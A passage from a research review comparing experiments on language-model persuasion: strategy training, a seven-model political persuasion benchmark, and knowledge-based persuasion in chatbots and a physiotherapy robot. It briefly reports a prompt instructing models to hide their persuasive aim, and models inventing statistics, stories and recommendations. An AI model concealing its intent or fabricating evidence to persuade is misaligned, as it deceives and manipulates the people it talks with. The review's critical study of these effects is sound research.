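After training, the models argued for 1,919 new claims without a strategy prompt, and GPT-4o sorted their messages by strategy. The table shows the number of messages for each strategy before and after training. A few labels are missing from the after-training counts for Qwen and Falcon.

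| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 1,357 → 1,295 | 305 → 271 | 334 → 292 |
| Flattery | 213 → 207 | 501 → 464 | 566 → 343 |
| Authority | 119 → 131 | 120 → 128 | 202 → 223 |
| Framing | 62 → 74 | 179 → 254 | 229 → 343 |
| Fluency | 33 → 59 | 161 → 178 | 241 → 279 |
| Repetition or scarcity | 17 → 46 | 18 → 53 | 7 → 9 |
| Four other listed strategies | 77 → 71 | 87 → 116 | 83 → 144 |
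| No strategy | 30 → 32 | 461 → 374 | 185 → 76 |
| Strategy not on the list | 11 → 4 | 87 → 80 | 72 → 207 |

Falcon's range of actions changed considerably, and it used much less flattery and more framing. Llama's range hardly changed. It still relied on argument quality about two-thirds of the time, and it rarely used scarcity, although scarcity had worked best for it.

The success rates are a more serious problem for the idea that the models had learned to choose well:

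| Model | No strategy prompt, before training | No strategy prompt, after training | Fluency prompt, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

When the models chose their own strategy, training raised success slightly for two models and lowered it for the third. A short prompt prescribing fluency worked much better than training for all three. Training helped more when the models also received a strategy prompt, at least for Llama and Falcon, so they may have learned to carry out strategies better without learning which one to pick.

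These results don't show what would persuade people. The fluency prompt encouraged the models to repeat their key message, and repetition alone has swayed simulated persuadees before.

### The same information prompt in seven models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a strategy prompt in two studies with 19,145 participants and seven models. Some participants talked with a model given a plain prompt to persuade the user, stay on topic and be concise. Others talked with a model given the information prompt from the British experiments. That prompt told the model to act as a canvasser who leads with new evidence, cites specific studies and builds a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.

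In Study 1 (August 2025), the models argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against a $15 federal minimum wage. In Study 2 (November 2025), they argued about the same issues but always against the participant's existing view. The main outcome was the share of people who agreed with the model's side afterwards, compared with a control group, so an effect of 0.192 means 19.2 percentage points. The last column shows how much further the information prompt moved people than the plain prompt did, on the original five-point scale.

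| Study and model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 | +0.09 |
| 1: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 | +0.12 |
| 1: GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 | −0.10 |
| 1: Grok 4 | 0.148 | 0.156 | +0.03 |
| 2: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 | +0.14 |
| 2: Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 | +0.06 |
| 2: GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 | −0.24 |
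| 2: Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 | +0.17 |

The clearest result is that OpenAI's models became less persuasive when the prompt prescribed a strategy. GPT-4.1's effect fell by 4.4 percentage points, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. GPT-5's effect fell by almost half overall, and it fell on both sides of both issues. When GPT-5 argued for the higher minimum wage, its effect fell from 28.4 points to 6.4.

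The gains are less certain. In Study 1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 gained less than 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained on the minimum wage but lost slightly on immigration. Gemini 3 did worse with the information prompt on one measure and better on the other, so it showed no clear change.

Chen and colleagues report that the information prompt had no overall advantage, in contrast to the British experiments. The conflict is smaller than it seems because their main measure counts only people who cross into agreement, so it misses someone who moves from strong to mild opposition. On the five-point scale, the information prompt did slightly better for both issues in both studies. The differences are equivalent to between 0.1 and 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a gain of 2.3 points in the British experiments. The losses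 for OpenAI's models reduced these differences.

The researchers offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier work. First, the models were different, which fits the large differences in the table. Second, the experiments on national elections banned facts instead of asking for more of them, and a ban might make a model worse in general. The concern about bans is reasonable, but it can't explain the difference from the British experiments, which used the same information prompt.

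### What GPT-5 did less often

To find out why the prompt had such different effects, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from Study 2 on ten strategies, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). They couldn't include GPT-4.1's conversations, which a technical fault had prevented them from recording. The table shows two models' average ratings on seven of the ten strategies, with the plain prompt first and the information prompt second.

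| Strategy | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named sources and numbers | 1.8 → 4.8 | 2.3 → 4.6 |
| Questions about the person | 4.0 → 2.8 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Replies tailored to the person's claims | 4.2 → 4.1 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 3.3 → 2.7 | 3.4 → 3.2 |
| Calls to action | 1.8 → 1.2 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | 3.1 → 3.6 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Arguing against the person | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.6 → 3.1 |

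Both models followed the instruction and cited far more evidence, but GPT-5 cut back on its other techniques more than Claude did. It asked fewer questions about the person, built less rapport and made fewer calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative.

The prompt hardly changed how closely either model's replies addressed what people had said. A model can answer a worry about tax with a statistic as easily as with a story, so prescribing a strategy does not necessarily make a message less specific to the person. However, a model that asks fewer questions has less information for tailoring its later replies.

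Chen and colleagues suggest that calls to action may explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt. Across all conversations, each additional point in the rating for calls to action went with 0.38 points more attitude change on the five-point scale. Ratings for sources and numbers had almost no relationship with attitude change. When the prompt prescribed a strategy, GPT-5's rating for calls to action fell by 0.61 points, which would predict a loss of 0.23 points in attitude change (0.61 × 0.38). The observed loss was 0.24.

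The match is probably a coincidence. Each additional point on the rating for arguing against the person was associated with 0.33 points less attitude change, so by the same method GPT-5 should have gained 0.17 points by arguing less. The causation may also run the other way. A model may propose writing to a representative because someone already agrees, and it has more to rebut when someone resists. In one printed conversation, the model wrote, "Great, glad we're on the same page!" and then immediately urged the participant to contact their representatives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations.

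The two prompts also differed in more than strategy. The information prompt lacked the plain prompt's request for concise replies in plain text, and it included an added instruction to hide the model's persuasive aim. GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models, and its users wrote the least. If the information prompt made GPT-5's replies much longer, people may have skimmed them. The survey also moved people on automatically after 500 seconds, so long replies would have left less time for conversation. Researchers could test whether length mattered by adding the request for brevity to the information prompt and changing nothing else.

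### Knowledge as a limit on strategy

An instruction isn't the only thing that shapes a persuader's range of actions. A chatbot can't honestly remind someone of a promise it has never heard about. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, build a theory on this point, which they call the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

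- **Self-knowledge** is information about the agent's own role and personality. A chatbot that has the role of a dietitian's assistant can speak with some authority about iron.
- **User-knowledge** is information about the person, from a profile or from the conversation. If the chatbot knows that someone once went a month without meat, it can praise the effort and build on it.
- **Context-knowledge** covers the subject and the situation, as well as persuasion itself. If the chatbot has today's canteen menu, it can recommend the lentil curry.

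In the theory, this knowledge determines which strategies the agent can use and how it uses them. Its behaviour then affects what people think of the message and of the agent, and both opinions influence whether people change their minds. Researchers can therefore change how the agent persuades people by changing what it knows instead of telling it what to do.

The main difficulty is that a language model can use a strategy without the knowledge it requires. GPT-3.5 told an impact story without knowing of any real child, and o3 invented statistics in MindGames. A model that lacks knowledge may therefore make false claims rather than become less persuasive. Vonschallen and colleagues recognize this risk and report that agents without relevant context-knowledge sometimes made up recommendations.

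They tested a simplified version of the theory with 113 people. A chatbot based on GPT-4 tried to change how participants allocated resources in three scenarios about fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers varied the user-knowledge, context-knowledge and self-knowledge in its prompt. User-knowledge included demographics, the person's tendency to conform, their involvement in the task and transcripts of earlier conversations. Context-knowledge included details of the training plans, foods or investments. Self-knowledge was a description of an extraverted, conscientious and assertive personality.

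User-knowledge and context-knowledge both made the chatbot more persuasive, mainly by improving users' opinions of the chatbot and, in turn, of its message. Self-knowledge had no significant effect. As the theory predicts, the chatbot also made more personalized arguments when it had user-knowledge and gave more accurate advice when it had context-knowledge.

This is one of the few positive results for tailoring that measures people's choices instead of their ratings of a message. But the sample was small, and the chatbot had several kinds of information about each user, so it isn't clear whether the demographics or the earlier conversations helped. The test also can't show whether the information had to be correct, because it had no group whose chatbot was given someone else's information. The much larger British experiments found only a small gain from personal data.

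### A robot that recommends physiotherapy

Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, looked more closely at how knowledge changes the way a model persuades. They had GPT-3.5 play a robot that tries to take an elderly patient to physiotherapy, and generated 14 dialogues, each with a different combination of information in the prompt. The patient's lines were the same in every dialogue: the patient wasn't in the mood, still wasn't up for it, had knee pain and finally might have the flu.

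Without a prescribed strategy, the model mostly expressed empathy and described the benefits of physiotherapy. In every dialogue, it stopped persuading when the patient mentioned flu. It usually responded to the knee pain by suggesting an adapted session, and in three dialogues it strongly recommended one, although it had no information that exercise would be safe for that knee. In four dialogues, it offered alternatives after the second refusal, but physiotherapists and caregivers had advised making three attempts.

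The added information changed some moves. An "assertive" personality led to more calls to attend, and an "expressive" one to more enthusiasm. When the added information included the patient's age, 85, the model sometimes mentioned grandchildren. Adding the time of day changed little except the greeting.

The scripted patient makes this a poor test of a model that adapts. The patient mentioned the knee pain at the same point whether or not the robot had asked for a reason, so asking could not reveal anything the robot would not have heard anyway. In a real conversation, asking early might have changed the rest of the exchange.

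In a second study, 27 people in Switzerland read five of the dialogues and rated whether each message would have convinced them. Messages scored significantly higher when the robot had a prescribed personality, and also when it was given the patient's age and former profession. Giving it information about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because GPT-3.5 already had that information. The researchers attribute the effect of the personal information to the messages seeming more assertive and expressive.

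These results are weak evidence about knowledge in general. Each kind of information about the patient or the context appeared in only one of the rated dialogues, so the benefit of a well-written reply could be mistaken for a benefit of knowledge. The assertiveness scale also covered whether a message was motivating, which is close to whether it was persuasive. The paper's list of dialogues and its description of the rating study differ on which dialogue included the patient's age and profession. If the analysis mixed up the two dialogues, the benefit attributed to personal information would be due to the information about physiotherapy.

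### Does prescribing a strategy get in the way?

Vonschallen and colleagues suggest in the physiotherapy paper that urging a model to use specific strategies "could hinder, rather than increase agent persuasiveness", compared with letting it adapt. They give this as a reason for their design but don't test it, since none of their prompts prescribed a persuasion strategy. The closest were prompts that prescribed an assertive or expressive manner, and these raised the ratings.

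The suggestion holds in some cases but not as a general rule. The information prompt made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than a plain request in Britain. But the information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight in Britain, and a fixed fluency prompt beat the models' own choices in tests by Ju and colleagues, though only with other models as the audience. These results suggest that models don't always choose the best strategy on their own.

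A narrower version of the idea is more plausible, namely that a fixed strategy reduces persuasiveness more when the model is already good at choosing its own. Study 2 by Chen and colleagues fits this loosely. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt, and its persuasiveness fell the most with the information prompt, while Grok 4 was the least persuasive and improved. But the study included only four models, and a model that does unusually well with one prompt by chance will tend to do worse with the next, even if neither prompt affects it.

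If the narrower version is right, strategy prompts should become less useful as models improve. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so a prompt that helped one of them may not help its successors.

A direct test would give the same model the same information about each person and vary only the instruction. One group would talk with a model that chooses its own strategies, another with a model told to use the best fixed strategy from an earlier test, and a third with a model told to use a strategy picked for someone else. The third group would serve as a control, as false personalization does. If the model's own choices persuaded people more than the borrowed strategies but less than the best fixed one, the model would be adapting to people, but not yet well enough to justify letting it choose.
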